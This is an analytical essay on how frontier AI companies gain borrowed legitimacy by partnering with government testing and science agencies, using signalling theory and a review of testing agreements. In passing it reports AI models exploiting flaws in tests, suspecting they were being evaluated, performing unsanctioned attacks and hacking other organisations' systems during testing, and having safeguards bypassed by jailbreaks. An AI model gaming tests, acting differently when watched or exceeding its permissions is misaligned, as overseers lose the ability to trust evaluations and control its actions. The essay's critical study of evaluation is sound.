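# Borrowed legitimacy when government science agencies partner with frontier AI developers

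## Government agencies, AI companies and borrowed legitimacy

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell models to government agencies, do research with national laboratories, and let public testing bodies examine new models before release. They also mention this work when they tell the public that a model is safe. Borrowed legitimacy is the trust a company gains from its association with a trusted body, beyond what that body has found or said about the company's product.

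Events in June 2026 show how a company can bring a government agency into an announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it had "made safe for general use". The underlying model was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and intervene when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. Three days later the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round these safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the model off for everybody and trained a better classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post announcing the model's return, Anthropic wrote that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),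 a government testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

This statement concerns only safeguards against misuse for hacking. The post gives no number of attempts, no success rate and no account of CAISI's method, and "extraordinarily strong" is the company's report of what the researchers think. The statement doesn't establish that the US government found Fable 5 safe, approved its release, or checked for different dangers, such as a model that deceives its users, though a reader could come away believing any of these.

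According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control means the chance that a product reaches people who should not have it. In a letter that DW described, Lutnick tied the decision to lift the restrictions to Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. A company could make those promises whether or not its model was safe.

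Only some of the press coverage kept the distinction. CyberScoop attributed its account of the CAISI tests to Anthropic. But an anonymous source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said Anthropic had finished testing with the government before the launch and had received approval to deploy Fable. The federal framework for such testing was voluntary, so it is unclear what an approval would have consisted of.

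Developers submit their AI models for government testing by choice, and there is no binding standard that a model must meet to pass. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that for cars, American officials run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards. People who know that system may naturally assume that "government-tested" means much the same for an AI model.

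### Safety claims, endorsement and legitimacy

A safety claim is a company's public statement that a model's risks are low enough, or its safeguards strong enough, for a given use. Anthropic's description of Fable 5 at launch is an example. Many other statements about safety are comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards better than earlier models did, and that it is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably stays within what its developers and users have authorised. The overview also discloses that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. A statement that a model is safer than the last one does not establish that it is safe enough. Readers must draw that conclusion themselves, and a government agency's name may make them more likely to do so.

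An implied endorsement is the impression that an agency vouches for a product when it has not said so. An agency's logo on a slide, a joint press release, or a true statement about testing may create this impression without anyone lying.

Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation acts properly and that its statements deserve acceptance. People hold this belief about the organisation as a whole, so they extend it to matters they have never checked. This helps everyone, because few people can check much, but it also allows legitimacy to be borrowed.

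A hypothetical example makes the definition of borrowed legitimacy more exact. Suppose a reader gives a company's safety claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and would raise that to 60 if she read everything the government testers found. Instead, she reads only one line that mentions the agency's name, and raises it to 75. The findings support 10 points of that rise, and the other 15 are borrowed. Now suppose the findings were poor, and reading them in full would have lowered her estimate to 40. The company has then borrowed 35 points, which is more than the visible rise of 25. Researchers can measure the 50 and the 75 by asking people. To determine whether a full reading would lead to 60 or 40, they need the testers' findings, which often only the company and the agency know.

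### The public bodies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement institute. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts consider that change more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not yet seen, MeriTalk reported. It has a budget of $10 million a year and, as of November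 2026, no permanent head.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models both before and after launch. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated at the outset that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions, and does not aim to designate any system "safe" through its evaluations. The department added that evaluations may be unable to assure that safeguards work. "Tested by AISI" therefore does not mean that AISI has judged a model safe.

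The US Department of Energy funds 17 national laboratories. Some design nuclear weapons, and several run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums state an intention to cooperate and usually create no enforceable duties. According to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), all 24 organisations are part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Some signatories already had projects with the department or its laboratories, while others had only expressed interest in reply to a public request for information.

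NASA, the American civil space agency, builds and flies spacecraft and does research in aeronautics and earth science. It is not responsible for testing commercial AI models on the public's behalf. An AI company that partners with NASA can borrow its reputation for careful engineering in general. Despite that reputation, the agency is subject to political pressure. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and recordings of meetings to show top officials pressing staff to adopt the president's new term for AI.

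The US defence department deals with AI companies mainly as a buyer of AI for military use. Its disputes with them can have little to do with whether a model is safe for the public. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### What an agency can be to a company

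An agency may buy a company's products, do research with it, supply it with computing or data, evaluate its models, regulate it, or promote its industry. A word like "partnership" in an announcement can mean any of these roles, although they differ greatly in what they reveal about safety.

| Role | Example | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An agency that pays to use Claude | Little, unless the agency tests the model before buying and publishes the results |
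| Research partner | The Energy Department's memorandums with 24 organisations | None directly; joint research may show that a model is useful |
| Supplier of computing or data | A national laboratory that gives a company time on a supercomputer | None |
| Evaluator | CAISI, AISI | Yes, for the risks and the version of the model that the agency tested |
| Regulator | The Commerce Department's export controls | Some, depending on the legal test that the agency applies |
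| Promoter of industry | An agency that opposes foreign regulation of its country's firms | None, and a reason to read its other statements with care |

A purchase is probably the easiest of these to misread. FedScoop reported in September 2026 that a newer model, Fable 5.1, had become available on Anthropic's service for government users. An agency's decision to buy a model doesn't show that the model is safe for other users, because the agency buys for its own purposes, with trained staff and its own security rules, and may accept risks that would be unacceptable in a product for teenagers. A purchase is stronger evidence of safety when testing comes first. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI is to support evaluation at the buying stage for the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency.

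Agencies also hold several roles at once. The Commerce Department contains both the office that withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and the centre that tested its safeguards. CAISI also has duties beyond evaluation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In August 2026 its parent body joined the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, though through two other centres (NIST, 2026). The British institute mixes roles to a lesser degree, since its founding paper presents safety work as a way to increase the adoption of AI in the country. This does not prove that either body slants its findings, but a reader told only that "a government agency tested the model" does not know what other aims the agency had.

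The company can also support the agency. In the post that cited CAISI's opinion, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to give them a significant amount of computing power. Testers may well need both, particularly on a small budget. But an evaluator that relies on the resources of the company it evaluates is in a different position from one that has its own.

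### The case that the trust is earned

Some of the trust that companies gain from these partnerships is earned. A company that lets experts attack its model takes a real risk, because they may succeed and tell others. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour, during a brief period of testing. Weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published an evaluation under the headline "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". Because testing can lead to disclosures like these, it is a poor choice for a developer that wants only an endorsement. Government testers also have knowledge that private ones lack. According to the British founding paper, only governments can run certain national security tests, because these depend on very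 sensitive information.

Testing can also improve the product. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that government researchers had earlier received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, and that their findings led to changes in the company's defences. If so, the tests give readers a real reason to trust the safeguards more. The companies also do not simply court government approval. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly objected to how the US government restricted access to their newest models in June 2026.

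This is a good argument, but how far it applies depends on two conditions. The first is that companies cannot choose when agencies test their models. At present they can, as in the case Ticong writes about, Anthropic's decision in September 2026 not to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side has given a public reason, and there may be a sound one. But when developers choose which models to submit, the public learns less from the news that an agency tested a model than it would if every model went through the same process. The second condition is that the public can learn what the testers found. Even when experts have access to a model, readers may see only the company's summary of the results. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the export controls, named AISI among the testers and emphasised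 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It left out the institute's partial progress, which the launch post had mentioned three days before.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

Whether companies borrow legitimacy from public agencies is really three questions, and no single kind of study can answer them all.

It is hard to measure whether association with an agency raises trust in a company's safety claims. Surveys can find out whom people trust, but someone who trusts NASA may not transfer that trust to a company NASA works with. Experiments come closer, because researchers can show two groups the same announcement, with the agency's name in only one version, and compare their answers. But participants have nothing at stake when they read a made-up announcement. Investors, business customers and lawmakers act with money or votes at stake, but it is hard to isolate what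 causes their behaviour. At the end of June 2026, for example, Fable 5 got a new classifier, was the subject of a favourable report about government testing and was freed from legal restrictions, all within a few days. Any of these could have caused any change in customers' behaviour that week.

No survey can settle whether the added trust is warranted, since people may be right or wrong to trust. Answering that question requires comparing what the agreement allowed the testers to do, what they did and found, and how the company then described it. Theory can also help by specifying when an agency's participation alone should change a reasonable person's mind. Secrecy makes the comparison difficult, because agencies have good reasons to withhold the details of a test on biological weapons, and an outsider would need those details.

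Unless an evaluator is independent of the company it evaluates, its findings give even a careful reader little to go on. Independence does not guarantee that trust is warranted, because a company can still use the name of an honest, well-funded evaluator to vouch for matters the evaluator never examined. The evidence for independence is institutional: who funds the evaluator, who appoints and dismisses its head, who can block a publication, where its staff worked before and where they go next, and whether it has ever published something that hurt a company it depends on for access. AISI dates from November 2023 and its American counterpart is no older, so both have short records. Aviation, medicine and pollution control offer decades of experience with inspectors and the firms they inspect, although a frontier model may have a successor within months, while an aircraft design stays fixed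 for years.

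## When an agency's name is evidence that a model is safe

Sociologists who study organisations and economists who study information have both asked what a firm gains by associating with a respected institution. The sociologists mainly explain why the association helps the firm. The economists' work is more useful for judging a safety claim, because it explains when the association should change a careful observer's mind.

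### How organisations gain legitimacy

Suchman (1995) distinguished three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy when they judge that it behaves as it should. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so readily, and take it so much for granted, that they hardly think to question it.

A government partnership can add to all three, whether or not the model is safe. An official whose staff use Claude every day has a practical reason to think well of Anthropic. Most people approve of submitting a model to government testers, so a developer that does this earns approval before anyone knows the result. A company whose models run in national laboratories may come to look like an ordinary part of the country's scientific equipment.

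*Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008), a review of research on organisations, gives a nearly pure example of borrowed legitimacy. The founders of early consumer watchdog groups linked their work to professors of home economics, who already had academic standing. The link made the new groups seem proper and shielded them from opposition. But *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (1990) warned that organisations that pursue legitimacy risk "protesting too much" and looking manipulative.

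In the best-known study of how much these ties help, Baum and Oliver (1991) followed child care organisations in Metropolitan Toronto from 1971 to 1987 and recorded which failed. Those with ties to public and community institutions were significantly more likely to survive, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. The benefit also depended on how legitimate the ties themselves were.

The centres may have survived for reasons other than their partners' reputations. As Haveman and David note, the ties brought resources as well as legitimacy, and a centre with public money may outlast its rivals even if no parent has heard of the arrangement. Institutions may also have chosen better-run centres as partners. More legitimate ties helped more, which suggests that reputation played a part, though a well-regarded partner may also be a richer one. Economists call the benefit that comes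 from the signal alone the certification effect, and some have tried to isolate it with data on energy grants. The study of the centres measured survival, and a centre can stay open for years without being any safer for children than one that closed.

### What makes a signal informative

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signalling to explain how people with private knowledge can convince people who lack it. According to the Nobel Prize's *A. Michael Spence*, his research treated education as a signal of productivity in job markets. Suppose an employer cannot tell able applicants from less able ones, but able people find it much easier to get a degree. If the extra pay for graduates justifies the effort only for able people, only they will enrol. The employer can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if it taught the graduates nothing useful. If the degree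 becomes so easy that everyone gets one, the employer learns nothing from it, an outcome economists call pooling.

An agency's name is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that a developer with an unsafe model would find that name harder to get. The Energy Department's memorandums with 24 organisations therefore give the public almost no evidence of safety, because a developer with a dangerous model could presumably have signed one as easily as a developer with a safe model. A favourable test result is better evidence, because a dangerous model is less likely to get one.

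A developer's decision to submit a model can also be evidence that the model is safe, but only if the agency will publish the result whatever it is. If bad results can stay private, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous risks little by submitting it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, a reader thinks a certain model has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, so of 100 models like it, she expects 60 to be safe and 40 to be unsafe. An agency tests all 100. Its test flags 70 per cent of the unsafe models and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the safe ones.

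| Test result | Safe models | Unsafe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious problem found | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Flagged | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| All models | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose the agency publishes every result, and the reader learns that it found no serious problem with her model. Her model is then one of the 66 that passed, of which 54 are safe, so her estimate of the chance that it is safe should rise to 54/66, or about 82 per cent. Odds give the same answer. A safe model passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent, so a pass is three times as likely if the model is safe. The odds of safety start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A pass therefore triples them to 4.5 to 1, which is again about 82 per cent.

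Now suppose she reads only that the model was "tested by the agency", a phrase that companies use whatever the result. The phrase is true of all 100 models, and 60 of them are safe, so her estimate should stay at 60 per cent. If the phrase raises it to 82 per cent, the company has borrowed 22 percentage points. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

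Selective disclosure, or publishing favourable findings and omitting unfavourable ones, makes silence informative. If companies announce every pass and say nothing about flags, a tested model with no announced result must be one of the 34 the agency flagged. Only 6 of those are safe, so the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is safe should fall to 6/34, or about 18 per cent.

If readers treated silence as a sign of bad results, companies would find it hard to hide them. The companies with the best results would publish. Readers would then think less of those that stayed silent, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the worst had anything to gain from silence. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and many do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played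 a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

In the example, readers who mistakenly ignore companies' silence give each of the 66 models with an announced pass an 82 per cent chance of being safe and leave the 34 models with no announcement at 60 per cent. Their average estimate is about 74 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the models are safe. The companies as a group have gained 14 points of trust without anyone telling readers anything false.

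Voluntary testing also partly protects companies that stay silent, because readers can't tell a developer with a bad result from one that was never tested. Suppose the agency tests only 50 of the 100 models, picked at random, and readers don't know which. On average, 33 models pass and their developers announce it. The other 67 include 17 that the agency flagged, 3 of them safe, and 50 that it never tested, 30 of them safe. When a developer announces nothing, readers should now lower their estimate of the chance that its model is safe only to 33/67, or about 49 per cent.

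Suppressing flags makes every published pass less informative, including those that careful testers gave to good models, whereas a pass keeps its meaning when companies merely withhold bad results. Suppose that half of all flags disappear before publication and those models receive the verdict "no serious problem found". That adds 3 safe models and 14 unsafe ones to the passes, so 57 of 83 are now safe, and a pass raises the reader's estimate that a model is safe only to about 69 per cent. An evaluator that fears losing access might suppress a flag without lying, by describing a serious problem as a minor one, and a reader would have no way to tell.

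### Questions for a reader to ask

Nobody knows the true percentages for a real model, so readers can't repeat this calculation when they see an announcement. They can still judge which way each part is likely to go by asking what the agency tested, whether the model could have failed, who chose what to publish, and whether the result bears on the company's claim. Several guides for policymakers and researchers recommend similar questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* asks what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as critically as any other scientific experiment.

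A model's name is not enough to identify what the agency tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports also specify the model's settings, tools, safeguards and harness (the surrounding software that lets a model carry out a long task). Changing any of these may change the result. For example, when Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June, tests of the old safeguards were no longer good evidence about the product customers could use.

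A pass is also weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have passed too. If the test in the example flagged only 20 per cent of unsafe models instead of 70, then 32 of them would pass along with the 54 safe ones, and a pass would raise the reader's estimate only from 60 to 63 per cent. A test can be this weak just because it is short. OpenAI cites UK AISI tests of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59 per cent when the testers let the model process ten times as much text, and it was still improving at the highest limit. A model that looks harmless in a short test may therefore be dangerous when an attacker lets it process much more text.

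A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of both noticing and deceiving could appear benign in an evaluation and behave differently after release. OpenAI reports that when Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. This makes the good result harder to interpret. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR, a non-profit evaluator, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

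The choice of what to publish matters because of the gap between 82 and 69 per cent, and because readers may not notice a finding that is left out. A reader should trust a result more if the agency publishes it directly, under a rule the agency set before the test. When the company writes the summary, omissions are hard to spot. Readers could notice the omission in Anthropic's June statement on the export controls only because the company had already published the missing finding elsewhere.

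Even an excellent test may cover a different danger from the one in the company's claim. Suppose that 20 of the 40 unsafe models in the example help hackers and the other 20 deceive their users. The agency tests only for help with hacking. It flags 14 of the models that help hackers and, by mistake, 2 of the deceptive ones and 6 of the safe ones. Of the 78 models that pass, 54 are safe, so a pass raises the estimate that a model is safe overall to only 69 per cent. A reader who mistakes a narrow test for a general one is therefore misled about as badly as one who trusts an agency that hides half its flags. With real models, it can be hard even to establish what the company is claiming. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not usually make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have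 no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

### Whether evaluations make the public complacent

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, disputes the assumption made so far that better evaluation is a good thing. He argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would yet stop or restrict a model because of an evaluation.

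These critics also argue that a company should have to prove its model is safe before releasing it. If it may release the model unless a tester shows that it is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the public. Testers can't prove that a model is safe, so in practice their failure to find a problem serves as permission. The critics add that evaluation takes up money, skilled people and political attention that could have gone into binding rules, and that news of expert testing reassures voters who might otherwise have demanded those rules.

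Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that the companies that create and sell AI also help design its evaluations, and that these evaluations serve as marketing, as a tool of governance, and as evidence for or against regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Hadfield-Menell (2025) describes a historical precedent for delay, in which calls for "evidence-based policy" helped postpone action and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

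Defenders of evaluations reply that governments would know even less without them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and that public, standardised tests are needed to close the gap. Taylor established CAISI and now runs an AI company, so he is hardly neutral, but one of his examples counts against the argument that evaluations make people complacent. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing, and at least in this case, the news made people more worried.

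Testing may also make regulation easier to enact. Lawmakers can hardly require companies to pass a test that nobody knows how to run, and a law is simpler to write when evaluators already have methods and staff. Hadfield-Menell also supports this side, arguing that regulation should begin by helping people identify and study the risks. On this view, a government can demand evidence from companies before there is conclusive proof of harm. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* treats trusting evaluations blindly and ignoring them as separate mistakes.

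The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the best available test of both arguments. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 211 findings of a potentially serious hazard in a particular model or at a particular developer. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

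These numbers support Alfour's premise that few people have to act on what evaluators find. They probably overstate how often companies ignore findings, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as having done nothing. The 40 findings that reached policy show that evaluations occasionally give governments usable knowledge. The study cannot show that evaluation caused the lack of binding rules, because that would require a comparison with places or periods with less testing, and nobody has made one.

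In the United States, testing may be turning into regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a federal framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, and says almost nobody knows what is in it. If this is right, the framework weakens the claim that testing displaces rules, but its secrecy leaves the public unable to ask any of the questions above. The export controls on Fable 5 also show that a government can act on a test result within days, although that result came from Amazon researchers, not a public evaluator.

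On balance, the complacency argument is a reason to attach duties to test results rather than to stop testing. In the worked example, the test identifies 28 of the 40 unsafe models. Companies with no duty to act may release those 28 anyway, but without the test nobody would know which models they were. Complacency is mostly harmful among the 66 models that pass, because 12 of them are unsafe and announcing good results gives people a reason to stop looking for those 12.

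### How readers actually respond

The calculations show how far a reader's trust should move, but not how far it does. The theories of legitimacy give only a rough idea, since they predict that association with an authority will help without saying how much or with whom. Some evidence suggests the association may not help at all. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, with 663 and 1,203 participants. The experiments described an organisation running a public consultation or a COVID-19 testing and vaccination centre, and varied whether authorities and peers supported it.

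Approval from authorities did not discernibly make participants think the organisation more proper. Criticism from authorities made them think it less proper, and outweighed strong support from peers. The strongest influence was whether the organisation was the type, public or private, that participants expected to do the job. If people react to AI companies in the same way, a government agency's praise would do little for a developer's reputation, but its criticism would do considerable harm. However, participants were judging familiar public services, and most people already have firm expectations about those. Most readers have no such expectations about who should test an AI model, so they may rely more on a name they recognise.

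## What the agreements say and how companies describe them

When a company names an agency in an announcement, the two have usually signed an agreement. The agreement determines whether the agency has to test anything, who pays for the work, and whether the public will see a result. Few readers look it up, and often they can't, because the parties publish only a press release.

### What the legal forms require

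A memorandum of understanding (MOU) places the fewest obligations on those who sign it. Usually, neither side can sue if the other does nothing, and neither has to pay the other or publish anything. An MOU can still settle who will see an unreleased model and how they will protect it, which a company wants to know before handing the model over. But the agency can only complain if the company later withholds a model.

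A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, goes further. Congress created the form in 1986 for joint research between federal laboratories and outside partners, and govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the official text of the statute, sets out the rules. The two sides agree on specified research, and both may contribute staff, buildings, equipment and intellectual property. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not give the company money. If the laboratory's staff invent something during the work, the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, while the government keeps the right to use the invention.

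The statute bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from its partner. The laboratory may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests, if those results would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. The agency can extend this period to 30 years if an invention needs longer to reach the market. Agencies must keep a record of every agreement, but the statute does not require them to publish one.

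These rules make sense for a new battery, since no company would develop one in a public laboratory if its rivals could read the notes. They fit AI model testing less well. A finding about how to defeat a model's safeguards could count as confidential business information, and five years is far longer than a frontier model stays current. A CRADA could therefore produce excellent evidence about a model, but the public might not be allowed to read it until nobody uses the model any more.

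The statute also lets a laboratory use a company's money to hire people who do not count towards the agency's staffing limits. A small testing centre might welcome this, though some of its testers' jobs would then depend on money from a company whose models they test. Agencies that use the law must review their conflict-of-interest rules. The statute's examples concern employees and former employees who negotiate licences or research agreements, not laboratories that come to depend on a partner's funds.

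CAISI has itself signed a CRADA. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research with a non-profit that makes open-source software for secure computation between organisations. Such research may improve later tests, but it does not involve judging any company's model.

A procurement contract is an ordinary purchase in which the company must deliver, the agency must pay, and either can go to court. Federal law reserves these contracts for goods and services that the government acquires for its own direct use, and the CRADA statute expressly excludes them. An agency can use a contract to require safety tests, and receive the results, before it accepts a product, which makes this potentially the strongest of the three forms. The government normally publishes the supplier's name and the sum, but getting the text of the contract may require a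 freedom of information request, and the commercial terms may be blacked out.

### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed separate memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The parties would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement does not specify how long before a release the institute gets a model, how much of it the institute can examine, or whether it may publish what it finds.

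Like the companies, the AI Safety Institute drew on an older reputation. NIST cited its more than 120 years of work in measurement science, but the institute was less than a year old, and there was not yet an agreed way to measure most of the risks it was to study.

The agreements have since changed. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 announcement was about research into "capabilities and safety risks", while the 2026 announcement is about national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international competition in AI, and does not contain the word "safety". Axios nevertheless headlined its report *U.S.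 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A spokesperson confirmed in that report that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs".

The testing may have changed less than the vocabulary, and the 2026 announcement is the more informative about access. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, and that experts from other parts of government may join the tests. This access is valuable because refusals would otherwise keep testers from seeing what the model could do for a successful attacker. But a test without safeguards cannot show how well the safeguards work. When a company announces only that CAISI has tested its model, readers don't know whether the centre measured the danger, the protection against it, or both.

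Neither announcement included the text of an agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether a company may delay or veto a report, though the centre's practice gives some clues. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they published one on OpenAI's o1. In most of the American tests described in the first report, testers got round the model's built-in safeguards. So the memorandums did not, at that time, stop the institutes from publishing bad news about a partner.

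The agreements did not oblige anyone to keep publishing results. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News, which also reported concern about White House influence over CAISI. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, where publication is even harder. NIST's page for CAISI does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Its developer, Z.ai, released it for anyone to download in June 2026, so CAISI did not need a company's permission to test it. Agreements that give testers early access to unreleased American models may therefore leave the public knowing less about those models than about a Chinese rival.

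More voluntary commitments followed in the second half of 2026, with even less in writing. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of tests of hacking ability. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Five weeks later the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. A company can truthfully announce that it takes part in both schemes, but readers cannot tell what participation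 involves.

### Two kinds of British agreement

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. It publishes some of the resulting safety evidence under its own name.

The British government has also signed broader memorandums with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are not legally binding, but the government published them online, so they are easier to check than the American testing agreements. The Anthropic and OpenAI memorandums have "AI opportunities" in their titles and deal largely with public services, investment and growth. The OpenAI memorandum also provides for a closer exchange of technical information with AISI. Because AISI belongs to the department that is trying to attract these companies, readers can easily take "a partnership with the UK government" to mean testing. A company could do nearly everything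 in the two "AI opportunities" memorandums without anyone testing its models.

### Laboratories, rovers and soldiers

The Energy Department's 24 memorandums for the Genesis Mission are weaker than their publicity suggests. Oracle confirmed that its agreement is non-binding, according to *Google, Oracle, Accenture, 21 Other Organizations Sign AI Agreements With DOE* (Collins, 2025). OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum that sets up a way to share information and leaves actual projects to "potential follow-on agreements". The texts also differ. The head of Radical AI, which has no active projects at the department, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" to tailor its memorandum to its specialism. The terms Anthropic or xAI signed may therefore differ from those OpenAI and Oracle have disclosed.

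By July 2026 the mission had secured more than $800 million in commitments from members of its consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The total does not show how much came from frontier AI developers. Still, the department and its partners help each other, and a department that relies on its partners' contributions has a reason to speak well of them.

Some of the department's other work with developers does concern the dangers of AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. This is real safety evidence, and only a government could have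 supplied the expertise. But the figure measures a filter for one kind of misuse, it comes from the company, and outsiders can't examine the classified knowledge behind it.

The same agency also oversees laboratories that are customers of AI developers. Anthropic described Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's expanded use of Claude as one of the largest deployments in the department's laboratories and a "blueprint" for government research. It listed nuclear deterrence among the fields that would benefit. Livermore was a buyer here, but a reader could easily suppose that the people who design nuclear weapons had examined Claude for danger and approved it.

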